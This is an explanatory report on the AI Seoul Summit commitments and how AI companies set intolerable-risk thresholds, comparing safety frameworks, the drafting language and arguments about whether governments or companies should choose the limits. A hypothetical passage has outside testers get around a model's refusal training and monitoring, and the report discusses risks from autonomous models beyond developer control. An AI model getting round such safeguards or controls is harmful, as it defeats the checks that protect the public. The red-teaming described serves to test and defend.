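# Company-Defined Thresholds for Intolerable AI Risk under the Seoul Commitments

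## What is an intolerable-risk threshold, and what did companies promise in Seoul?

An intolerable-risk threshold is the point at which an AI company deems a severe risk from one of its models intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The idea comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Each company promised to set such thresholds for its own models and to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below them. The pledge set no common threshold, but it provided for outside advice, including from the government of the country where each company has its headquarters.

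The pledge applies to "frontier AI", which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The dangers companies usually consider are help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that act on their own in ways their developers cannot control.

### The summit and the pledge

The United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, after the UK held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed a general statement on cooperation, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and ministers agreed a second statement the next day. The two host governments brokered the company pledge, which was separate from these statements.

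In the UK government's opening-day press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it a world first for so many leading companies from different parts of the globe to agree to the same AI safety commitments. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, nine of the sixteen companies were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two were South Korean (Naver and Samsung Electronics) and two were from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The other three were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. The list includes no British companies, although the UK had done much to bring about the pledge.

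Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported. These four brought the total to twenty, a few days before the next summit in the series, the AI Action Summit in Paris.

Each of the original signatories was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The full text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups the companies' commitments under three "outcomes". The first, which includes the thresholds, is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. The second is that they hold themselves accountable by giving named roles and enough resources to this work. The third is that they are open about it with outsiders, including governments, except where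 openness would increase risk or disproportionately expose commercial secrets. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model at all.

This last promise is strongly worded, but the text provides for no inspector and no penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the pledge in the press release and said regulation would have to accompany it.

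### How a safety framework works

Most safety frameworks consist largely of if-then rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped develop the approach, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or further development until they are. The primer calls X a "tripwire".

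Suppose a developer adopts a rule about hacking. If a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, the developer will release it only with safeguards that reliably stop customers from using it that way, and will protect the model's weights from theft. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and may be able to undo its safety training.) The developer's engineers cannot test this on real companies, so they build twenty practice networks and set an alarm to trigger if the model breaks into five. They choose a low number because a more skilful user could get the model to do things the tests miss.

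The first model breaks into one network, and the developer releases it as usual. The next model breaks into eight, so the rule now applies. The developer trains the model to refuse hacking requests, adds a system that monitors how customers use it, and pays outside testers to try to get around both safeguards. The testers succeed within an afternoon, so the developer delays the release. Two months later, a new team tries for three weeks and fails. By then the security staff have moved the model's weights to better-protected servers, and the developer releases the model. If no safeguard had held, the rule would have prevented the release. A stricter rule might also have stopped the model's development.

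The developer made every choice that decided the outcome, even though the rule looks mechanical. It picked five break-ins rather than two or twelve, and it judged what counted as a well-defended network and when the testers had tried hard enough. Another developer could adopt a rule with the same wording and release the second model on the first day.

Real tests leave even more to judgement, because researchers often can't safely test the capability in question. The Carnegie primer describes the ideal experiment for weapons, in which researchers give determined people without relevant expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, but researchers can approximate it with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive.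 The most common method at the time was to set the model problems easier than the real task, such as questions in biology or chemistry. A low score is good evidence that the model is far from the tripwire, but a high score is much harder to interpret, since a model can answer exam questions well and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory.

Companies have had to act on such unclear results. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers that announced in 2025 either that a new model had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. These developers applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

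If-then rules appeal partly because people who disagree about AI can accept the same one. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities within a year will expect the safeguards soon. Someone who thinks they are decades away, or will never come, can agree to the rule because they expect it to require little more than some testing. This may help explain how sixteen companies with very different products and views could sign one text, but it also means that readers can infer little from a signature about how much risk a company thinks there is.

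### Five terms, and a dam

The word "threshold" has several meanings in this field, and the example of a dam above a town makes them easier to tell apart. The dam figures in the table are invented.

| Term | The dam | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The owner will accept at most one chance in 10,000 each year of a deadly breach, from all causes together | The most risk that a company says it will accept, from which it can derive other thresholds |
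| Risk threshold | The estimated chance that a flood breaches the dam and kills more than 100 people reaches one in 50,000 a year | The estimated likelihood of a harm of given severity reaches a stated level |
| Capability threshold | The water reaches the 40-metre mark | The model can do a stated thing, such as give a novice material help with a biological weapon |
| Residual risk | The danger that remains once the spillway and the warning sirens are working | The risk that remains after the company has applied its safeguards |
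| Marginal risk | The danger that a new dam adds on a river where an old one already threatens the town | The risk that a model adds beyond what other models and tools already make possible |

In the dam example, the water level corresponds to a model's capabilities. An inspector can read it off a gauge, but it is only a proxy for the danger. The town cares about the chance of a breach, which nobody can measure directly. Engineers have to estimate it from rainfall records and the condition of the concrete.

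In a well-run system, each threshold follows from the owner's risk tolerance. The owner divides that tolerance among floods, earthquakes and faulty gates, which gives a risk threshold for each. Engineers then work out how high the water can rise before the chance of a flood breach reaches its threshold, and they paint the mark there. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that AI companies follow much the same order. They would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace the paths by which a model could cause harm, and use both to help choose the capability that triggers safeguards. The paper recommends relying mainly on the capability threshold in day-to-day decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable.

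A company can also set a threshold at a capability level that looks dangerous without ever calculating the risk. It can still measure whether a model has reached the threshold just as well, but people outside the company can't tell from the threshold how much risk it has accepted on their behalf.

Other industries publish numerical risk limits. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation guidance under which the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

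The meaning of "risk threshold" varies between documents. Koessler and colleagues reserve the term for limits that combine likelihood and severity, and they note that what OpenAI called risk thresholds were really capability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues use it for almost any limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing companies, because a developer may know well what its model can do but have little idea how likely harm is.

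The other two terms, residual risk and marginal risk, change what a company compares with its threshold. Under the Seoul text the test is residual risk, so a very dangerous model may still pass if its safeguards are good enough. A company that uses marginal risk looks at how much risk the model adds to what is already available. If that includes rivals' latest models, a new model that would have looked alarming on its own may seem to add almost nothing.

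### The practice before the pledge

The research organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, had already worked out this approach in 2023, the year before the Seoul commitments, under the name "responsible scaling policy". *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes such a policy as specifying what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR thought that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and saw these policies as a first step that concerned companies could take on their own.

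Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with inspiring it. The company sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter precautions at each level. It placed its own models of the time at level 2. Level 3 would begin when a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, which is a marginal-risk test, or when it showed low-level autonomous capabilities. If safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would have to pause training more powerful models. In the policy itself, Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of the scale it had in mind, counting only harm that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

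The British government was by then encouraging the practice. Before the Bletchley summit, the Technology Secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and they did so on 27 October 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government issued guidance at the same time, titled *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The practices it described included specifying risk thresholds in advance and committing to specific mitigations.

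OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. It would score each model as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. After safeguards, a model had to score medium or below to be released to users, and high or below to be developed further. OpenAI described the levels as speculative and expected to refine them. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the chief executive would make the day-to-day decisions on applying the levels and that the board could overrule him.

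Google DeepMind was the third company to publish such a framework, on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) defined "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. They promised tests that would give warning before a model reached one of these levels. They called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it fully working by early 2025, when the Seoul signatories' frameworks would also be due.

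The Seoul commitments therefore turned an existing practice at three companies into a promise by sixteen, with a deadline. The early movers did not have to change much. In the press release, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the pledge as a way to spread practices like OpenAI's existing framework. When the deadline arrived, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) cited that same framework from December 2023, with a revised version to follow later in the year.

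The Seoul commitments added an expectation that people outside the company would help decide where to set the thresholds. Whether this reduced the companies' control over the decision depends on what the wording on thresholds and government input required of signatories, how much it allowed thresholds to vary between companies, and whether the companies' home governments ever gave input.

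## What did the wording on thresholds and government input require?

In paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, companies promise to "set out thresholds" for intolerable risk, assess whether a model has breached them, and monitor how close it is to doing so. These promises follow the words "They will", while the rest of the paragraph uses "should". Thresholds "should be defined with input from trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", and should align with relevant international agreements to which a company's home government is party. Companies should also explain how they decided on the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which their models would pose intolerable risk.

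Signatories therefore made a firm promise to have thresholds and to check their models against them. Their promise to involve others was weaker, and how much weaker depends on the wording of a few phrases.

### "Will" and "should"

The commitments are voluntary, so neither verb creates a legal duty, but drafters of international texts choose such words carefully. Rajamani (2016), in *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, explains that in the climate treaty "will" implies a promise or an expectation, while "should" only recommends. A similar choice nearly prevented the treaty's adoption in the final hours of negotiation. The last draft used "shall" for developed countries' emission targets, which the United States could not accept. After intense negotiation, the secretariat declared the word a typographical error and changed it to "should".

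The comparison with treaties is loose, because companies are not states and the Seoul commitments are not a treaty. Guides to drafting non-binding texts between governments are a closer match, but they disagree about which verbs to use. In the talk *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions, terminology or blocks*, Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer who advises the British Foreign Office, recommends "will" wherever a treaty would have "shall". The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* recommends "should" or "intend to", and warns that "will" may leave readers unsure whether a text is binding.

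In British usage, "will" is about the strongest verb a voluntary text can use, and "should" is weaker. An American drafter might see "should" as the ordinary verb for a political promise. But Paragraph II uses both verbs in successive sentences, so the drafters probably meant different things by them. It would still be a mistake to rely too much on any single word, because the drafters were not perfectly careful. The opening sentence of the commitments uses "undertake", which both guides warn against.

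"Should" is also stronger than "may". *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the word for internet standards. Someone may have valid reasons to ignore a "should", but only after understanding and weighing the full implications. Something like this is probably the fairest reading of paragraph II. A company may set its thresholds without outside input, but it needs a reason, and the explanation that goes with the thresholds is the obvious place to give it.

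### Who counts as a trusted actor?

The commitments define "home governments" but not "trusted actors", and they don't specify who must trust these actors. The phrase most naturally means actors the company trusts. Paragraph VII uses the same phrase for those with whom companies should share details too sensitive to publish, which suggests actors who can keep information confidential. They need not be independent of the company. Eight months after the summit, Belfield (2025) was still asking who should receive such information in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*. A ministry, a university biologist, a research group such as METR, a trade association or a paid consultant could all qualify as trusted actors.

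The word "including" places home governments in this group, but the words "as appropriate" follow. Without them, a company would have found it hard to justify not consulting its government on thresholds. Since no comma separates "as appropriate" from "home governments", it most naturally applies to governments alone. On this reading, companies should always take input from someone, and from their government only where appropriate.

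Paragraph II does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so the decision falls to the company. The drafters could have left it to governments. Paragraph I, on risk assessment, mentions evaluations by home governments and by "other bodies their governments deem appropriate", so governments choose those other bodies. Rajamani warns that phrases such as "as appropriate" give parties more room for self-serving interpretations, and points out that the phrase softened even a "shall" in the Paris Agreement. In paragraph II it qualifies a "should", so both the verb and the qualifier weaken the part about governments.

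The word "input" also sets a weak requirement, since the company is free to reject the views it receives. The commitments do not specify whether input means a formal review or a phone call. But defining a threshold "with input" does imply that the company gets those views before the threshold is finished.

The sentence is also in the passive voice. Thresholds "should be defined" with input, but no one in particular has to ask for it or give it. Rajamani observes that a provision without a subject may create expectations of a regime and its institutions instead of its individual members, but the Seoul commitments have no institutions. Governments did not sign them, and in the Seoul Declaration the leaders only noted them. A company that writes to its government and gets no reply has probably done all that the wording could require.

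*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the UK government published seven months before the summit, suggested that companies set thresholds in consultation with outside stakeholders, including government authorities. A company would then inform the authorities when a model met a threshold and describe the safeguards it proposed. It would inform them again before releasing the model, once it had reassessed the remaining risk. Paragraph II does not require companies to notify authorities in either case. However, the earlier document was a list of options, and the government stressed that it was not mandating any combination of them, whereas the companies in Seoul committed to what Paragraph II describes.

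### Paragraph VIII and the press release

Paragraph VIII partly makes up for this. Each company "will" explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, civil society, academics and the public are involved in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its safety framework is adequate, and checking whether it follows that framework. The list does not name thresholds, but they are part of the framework, so an explanation that left them out would be incomplete.

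The words "if at all" in paragraph VIII show that the drafters foresaw companies that involved nobody. Such a company must say so to comply, because the paragraph's verb is "will". The exception for commercial secrets and dangerous information does not remove this duty, since paragraph VII applies that exception to paragraphs I to VI. A company could reasonably keep its government's advice confidential, but it would still have to disclose whether the government was involved. This disclosure is more useful than the promise of input for anyone trying to find out who influenced a threshold.

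The UK government used firmer wording in its press release that day, writing that companies "will take input from trusted actors including home governments as appropriate". This kept the qualification but changed "should" to "will" and made the companies responsible for taking input. Tech Monitor likewise reported that signatories had pledged to take input from outside parties such as governments or independent watchdogs. A year later, Wilhelm (2025) went further in *AI Policy Corner*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describing multiple stakeholders who would "collaboratively identify" unacceptable levels of risk. Under paragraph II, their role is to advise the company, which sets the thresholds. The weaker wording applies because the companies agreed to the commitments, not the press release.

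### Which government is "home"?

The twenty signatories have six home governments, based on where they are headquartered. The table also shows which of these governments joined the two statements that countries agreed at the summit, according to the Australian government's copy of the leaders' declaration and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

| Home government | Companies that signed in May 2024 | Companies that joined in February 2025 | Leaders' declaration | Ministers' statement |
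|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia | Yes | Yes |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai | No | No |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | None | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None | No | Yes |
| Canada | Cohere | None | Yes | Yes |
| France | Mistral AI | None | Yes | Yes |

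The US government is the home government of more than half of the signatories, so the provision on input from home governments depends heavily on whether one administration is interested in giving it.

The table also matters for the sentence on international agreements, because a company has to consider only the agreements its own government has joined. Chinese and American developers could therefore face different requirements under the same wording. The sentence had little practical effect in 2024. It refers to agreements to which a government is "party", a term used for treaties, and neither Seoul statement was a treaty. All six governments are party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but the convention has no standard for how much help an AI model may give someone who wants to build one. The sentence would matter more if governments agreed on a threshold of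 their own.

The United Kingdom, despite its part in the pledge, is missing from the table because no signatory on the official list has its headquarters there. The one complication is Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, which has its headquarters in London. The better reading is that Google's home government is the United States, because the definition refers to the organisation that signed, and the list in the UK government's text of the commitments has only "Google", a company with its headquarters in California. One could argue that Britain is the home government of the people who write Google's thresholds, since the UK's press release listed the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind" and Google's safety framework appears under DeepMind's name.

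Britain has no special claim to be consulted, but this makes little difference because any signatory may treat the British government, or its AI Security Institute, as a trusted actor.

### What a threshold can be made of

A footnote to the word "thresholds" adds two sentences. The first allows companies to define thresholds using model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment, "and/or other relevant risk factors". For the danger of cyberattacks, a developer could choose any of these:

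- The model can break into a well-defended company network without human help.
- The estimated chance that the model contributes to an attack costing over $1 billion exceeds one in 100 a year.
- Outside testers can get around the model's safeguards in less than a day.
- The developer would be publishing the weights of a model with advanced hacking skills, so that anyone could run it without supervision.

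Each would count as a threshold under the footnote, but there is no simple way to tell which is strictest, because a model could cross one and stay well short of the others.

Capability thresholds, the first kind in the list, also fit awkwardly with the test of residual risk in paragraph IV. Monitoring customers, for example, can lower the risk a model poses without reducing its skill at hacking. Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company has to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, and the commitments contain no measure of adequacy. Companies have tended to describe it in general terms. One passage from the Emirati company G42's framework, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for safety "strong enough to resist sophisticated attempts" to get around the safeguards. Two honest testers could disagree about whether a model meets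 that standard.

The footnote's second sentence, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," partly addresses this kind of vagueness, but it doesn't specify who should be able to assess this. The 2023 British guidance was clearer, and proposed thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

Almost any threshold with a test attached will do if only the company must be able to tell whether a model has crossed it, but many fall short if outsiders must be able to tell too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which make it difficult for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. There is a fair argument that the footnote covers outsiders, because paragraph II already has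 companies assess their own models and the footnote would add very little if it concerned only them. But nobody has the authority to settle which reading is correct.

### What the text leaves out

The commitments set no minimum level, so a company can place its threshold at a thousand deaths or at a million. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* noted that there was still no single authoritative set of thresholds.

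The commitments also do not list the risks that companies must address. Companies must address "severe" risks, but the commitments do not define the word, so a developer that thought biological weapons were an unlikely problem could leave them out.

There is also no official arbiter of compliance. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that grades AI companies on their promises, concluded shortly after the Paris summit that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six of them an F, and its best grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic. It also judged every company's thresholds vague, including those in detailed published frameworks. These grades may well be fair,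 but they have no more official standing than a company's own view that it has complied.

### The weakest threshold that would pass

The effect of all this is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a developer wants to comply with every sentence on thresholds, including those with "should", while giving up as little freedom as possible. It might publish this:

> We would consider a risk intolerable, unless adequately mitigated, if one of our models could (1) give a person with no scientific training complete and correct instructions for making and releasing a virus able to kill a million people, or (2) shut down a national power grid for a month without human help. Before each major release, we will test for both and record how close the model comes. We chose these levels because lesser harms are already possible without AI. One intolerable situation would be a school-leaver starting a pandemic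 from a garage by following our model's instructions. A retired civil servant who advises us commented on a draft. We did not think it appropriate to consult our government, and no other outsider is involved in our safety work.

Another developer wants to show how seriously it takes the matter:

> We will never release a model that poses an unacceptable risk to society. Officials from our home government and two others helped us write this policy, and they will examine every new model with us before release. If they have serious concerns, we will wait.

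The cautious-sounding statement fails and the grudging one passes.

| Requirement | The grudging statement | The cautious-sounding statement |
|---|---|---|
| Set out thresholds | Passes, with two | Fails, because "unacceptable" only repeats the question |
| Assess breaches and monitor how close a model is | Passes, with tests before each major release | Fails, because the examiners have no threshold to compare a model with |
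| Take input from trusted actors | Passes, with one adviser | Passes easily |
| Include home governments as appropriate | Passes, because the company judged it inappropriate | Passes easily |
| Align with international agreements | Passes, because none sets a conflicting level | Passes for the same reason |
| Explain the choice and give specific examples | Passes, just about | Fails, with neither |
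| Explain how outsiders are involved (paragraph VIII) | Passes, by admitting how little they are | Passes |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. A strict reader might object that a company needs a better reason for leaving out its government than that it "did not think it appropriate". But the second case depends on the requirement to "set out thresholds", which is a "will". That developer broke a firm promise by not setting out thresholds, even though it gave three governments a say over every release. The developer that consulted only a single retired official kept to the wording.

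The grudging statement is also far more permissive than normal practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which describes growing agreement that a model crosses a critical line when its help "meaningfully reduces" the expertise, resources or time that low-skill actors would need to create a biological threat. A model could cut the time needed from five years to one and still not provide the complete instructions that the grudging developer's threshold requires. Paragraph II allows a threshold this lax. In one respect the lax threshold even fits the text better, because a biologist can check whether a set of instructions is complete more easily than whether a reduction is meaningful. A company that worried mainly about the footnote's second sentence might end up with a cruder and higher threshold.

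If "should" is only a recommendation, the statement could be even shorter. The company could drop the explanation, the example and the adviser, leaving two thresholds, a promise to test for them and an admission that no outsider was involved.

In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published no safety framework: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise found that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three from China, had not kept the promise to publish. A company with no published thresholds has not done the first thing listed in paragraph II, whatever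 "should" means.

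## Why were companies left to set their own thresholds?

When the Seoul summit ended on 22 May 2024, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said companies would set "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together on thresholds "where risks become severe". The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, includes her remarks but gives no reason for the split.

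The countries had just promised to work out when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards. The most natural reading is that governments would identify the dangerous capabilities, and each company would decide how much risk it could accept once its safeguards were in place.

Officials did not regard the matter as settled. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) asked, "Who should set thresholds and why?" in *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, its call for papers for a November 2024 meeting. It also described the science of AI safety as young. AISI gave this as a reason for holding the conference, not for leaving thresholds to companies, but it is about as close as officials came to an explanation.

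The other likely reasons, inferred from the circumstances of the summit, are that developers know their own models best, that they can revise a policy quickly, and that rival governments would have struggled to agree on a common limit. These are serious arguments, but there is no direct evidence that they persuaded the commitments' drafters.

### Two decisions in one threshold

Choosing an acceptable level of risk and working out which models would exceed it are separate tasks, and different people could do them.

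Suppose a government decides that an AI model may add at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Its intelligence services think that about 50 people a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help. The developer tests two versions of the model and estimates that each attempt would have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding with the weaker version. Fifty attempts would then add a risk of one in 20,000, which is within the limit. With the stronger version, each attempt would have a one-in-100,000 chance, and the added risk would be one in 2,000, which is five times the limit. The developer therefore sets its capability threshold between the two versions, and any model above it will need better safeguards.

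The developer is the best judge of how much its model helps an attacker. The intelligence services know more about how many people would try, and if that number is 500, even the weaker version breaks the limit. Koessler and colleagues similarly say that companies know their models and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. But somebody still has to choose the limit of one in 10,000, because no test or intelligence report can determine it.

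Koessler and colleagues argue that "ideally regulators, but at least companies" should define risk thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives to consider harm to outsiders. A regulator could set the acceptable level of risk, let each company find capability thresholds and safeguards that meet it, and then check the company's reasoning. The regulator might also have to estimate the risk itself, since a company that must stay below a limit has an incentive to underestimate it.

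Donelan's division of labour let companies decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues would prefer that the state decide this and that companies translate its decision into technical terms.

They think a risk threshold should inform a capability threshold but not determine it. In the example above, the number of attackers and their chance of success are both guesses, and if either is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the answer. A company should therefore also use expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design, such as several independent safeguards. It might even keep a capability threshold that seems too lax based on the estimates, if the capability is very beneficial or the estimates seem unreliable.

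This is sensible advice for an honest company, but a company looking for an excuse could use it as one. Koessler and colleagues recognize this danger. One of their main arguments for risk thresholds is that a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. To make it harder to produce low estimates deliberately, they suggest giving different outside assessors different steps of the same attack, so that one judges how hard it is to obtain a pathogen and another how hard it is to release it.

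Koessler and colleagues did not propose a numerical threshold for AI. Most regulators in other industries seem to have copied limits from one another, and some have looked at risks people already run, such as driving. AI may need a proper cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. Someone would then have to weigh scientific advances against possible deaths and decide how cautious to be when every estimate is uncertain. The Dutch nuclear regulator, for example, requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

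### The case for leaving it to companies

The best-documented argument is that nobody knew how to measure the risk, which was still largely true two years later. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to estimate risks from AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose model operates in open-ended conditions and can fail in ways nobody has listed. There is also no record of AI catastrophes to check forecasts against.

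The probabilities in a risk estimate are hard to combine. Most current estimates treat the steps of an attack as independent, but a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. An estimate with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be linked like this. A government that set a numerical threshold in May 2024 would have been guessing, and there was some reason to let several companies try different approaches first.

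The weakness of this argument is that the companies were guessing too. Poor measurement is a reason for anyone to avoid precise numbers, but it has little bearing on who should choose the threshold. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, made a similar point before the Paris summit in *AI risk thresholds*, which urged governments to adopt rough interim thresholds and refine them later. These would be based on AI abilities such as self-replication or helping with biological synthesis. The paper noted that experts in radiology and food safety had set limits by consensus where experimental data were scarce.

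A second argument is that developers know which safeguards are practical and can study a model months before anyone outside sees it. This is a good reason to have them propose capability thresholds, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, because even a perfect understanding of a model gives no special insight into how much risk other people should have to accept. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted developers to produce the basic risk estimates and outsiders to challenge them with independent information. They also warned against letting the same organisation advise and audit a developer.

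Companies can also update thresholds faster than governments can. A company can rewrite its policy when a new model surprises it, but a government may need a consultation or a new law. By then, the threshold may address a problem that no longer exists. This argument applies mostly to capability thresholds. If the public will accept one chance in 10,000 of a disaster, a new kind of model gives it no reason to accept more or less risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that a regulator could set a lasting limit on risk and let companies keep updating the technical rules for staying within it.

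The politics of the summit may have mattered more than any of this. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, could sign the companies' pledge even though China did not join the ministers' statement. If the pledge had required companies to follow limits set by governments, governments would first have had to agree on those limits, and fewer companies might well have signed.

CFG thought that international agreement was feasible. In civil nuclear power, for instance, an international agency outlines what national regulators should do, and each country decides how to do it. This shows that countries can share standards without sharing a regulator, but not that they could have agreed on standards for AI by May 2024, only six months after the Bletchley summit.

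### The case against

The main objection is that the people who choose the threshold are not the people who would suffer if it were too high. An engineered pandemic would kill people who had never used the model that helped cause it, including many in countries with no AI companies. The same damage can also be more serious in some countries than in others, since a rich country might be able to repair a ruined power grid that a poor one could not. A company has no obvious way to weigh these differences on everyone's behalf.

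Companies can fairly argue that the threat of lawsuits and a ruined reputation gives even a selfish developer reason to avoid moderate harms. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and a pandemic could do far more damage than that. A developer with a lenient threshold would keep the extra revenue if all went well but bear only part of the loss if it didn't.

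Competition makes this worse. If a developer holds a model back, a rival may release a similar one the next month, and the developer will have lost customers without making anyone safer. Koessler and colleagues list a rival's likely release among the considerations that influence a company's decisions. They also warn that if developers measure the risk of a new model against the models they expect from rivals, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

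Risk can build up even if no single decision looks reckless. If ten successive models each add 10 per cent to the existing risk, the total rises to about 2.6 times its starting level, although each developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

Competition might also reward caution, since business customers may prefer a supplier that can show its products are safe. They are likely to do so for faults that would hurt their own business, but a bank has much less reason to care whether its customer-service model could also help someone make a weapon.

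Another problem would remain even if every company were careful. If each of the twenty signatories accepted a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about one in 50 per year. No company would have chosen that figure, and none could do much to lower it alone, so only someone who looks at all the developers together can limit the total risk.

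Governments would not necessarily choose good thresholds. They may want their own AI companies to win, or may dislike bad news. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues admired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a way to bring together many scientists' estimates, but noted that governments with an interest in low estimates could pressure it. Regulators also disagree. Among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

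The main advantage of having governments set the thresholds would be accountability, because voters in a democracy can remove a government that accepts too much risk on their behalf but have no such power over a company's board. Governments would not necessarily set strict thresholds, or even consistent ones.

### Margins of safety

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) favors setting stricter thresholds while the risk cannot be measured well, rather than waiting for better methods. The team at the University of California, Berkeley, published the paper in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, after consulting people from industry, government, universities and civil society. They wanted thresholds that were "good, not perfect" and that erred on the side of safety.

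In practice, this means acting before a model reaches the capability level that people fear. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the threshold would be the point where a model becomes substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. A developer that plans to publish the model's weights might set the threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert, because it cannot recall the weights later.

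They also recommend that some thresholds ignore safeguards, because users can get around nearly all of them. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments, which apply thresholds to the risk that remains after safeguards.

The same caution applies to test results. Suppose the threshold is a 20 per cent improvement in what novices can do, and a trial finds an improvement of 15 per cent, with a plausible range from 5 to 30. The model passes on the average figure but fails on the upper end of the range. Raman and colleagues would have the developer run a larger trial to find out whether the true improvement reaches the threshold.

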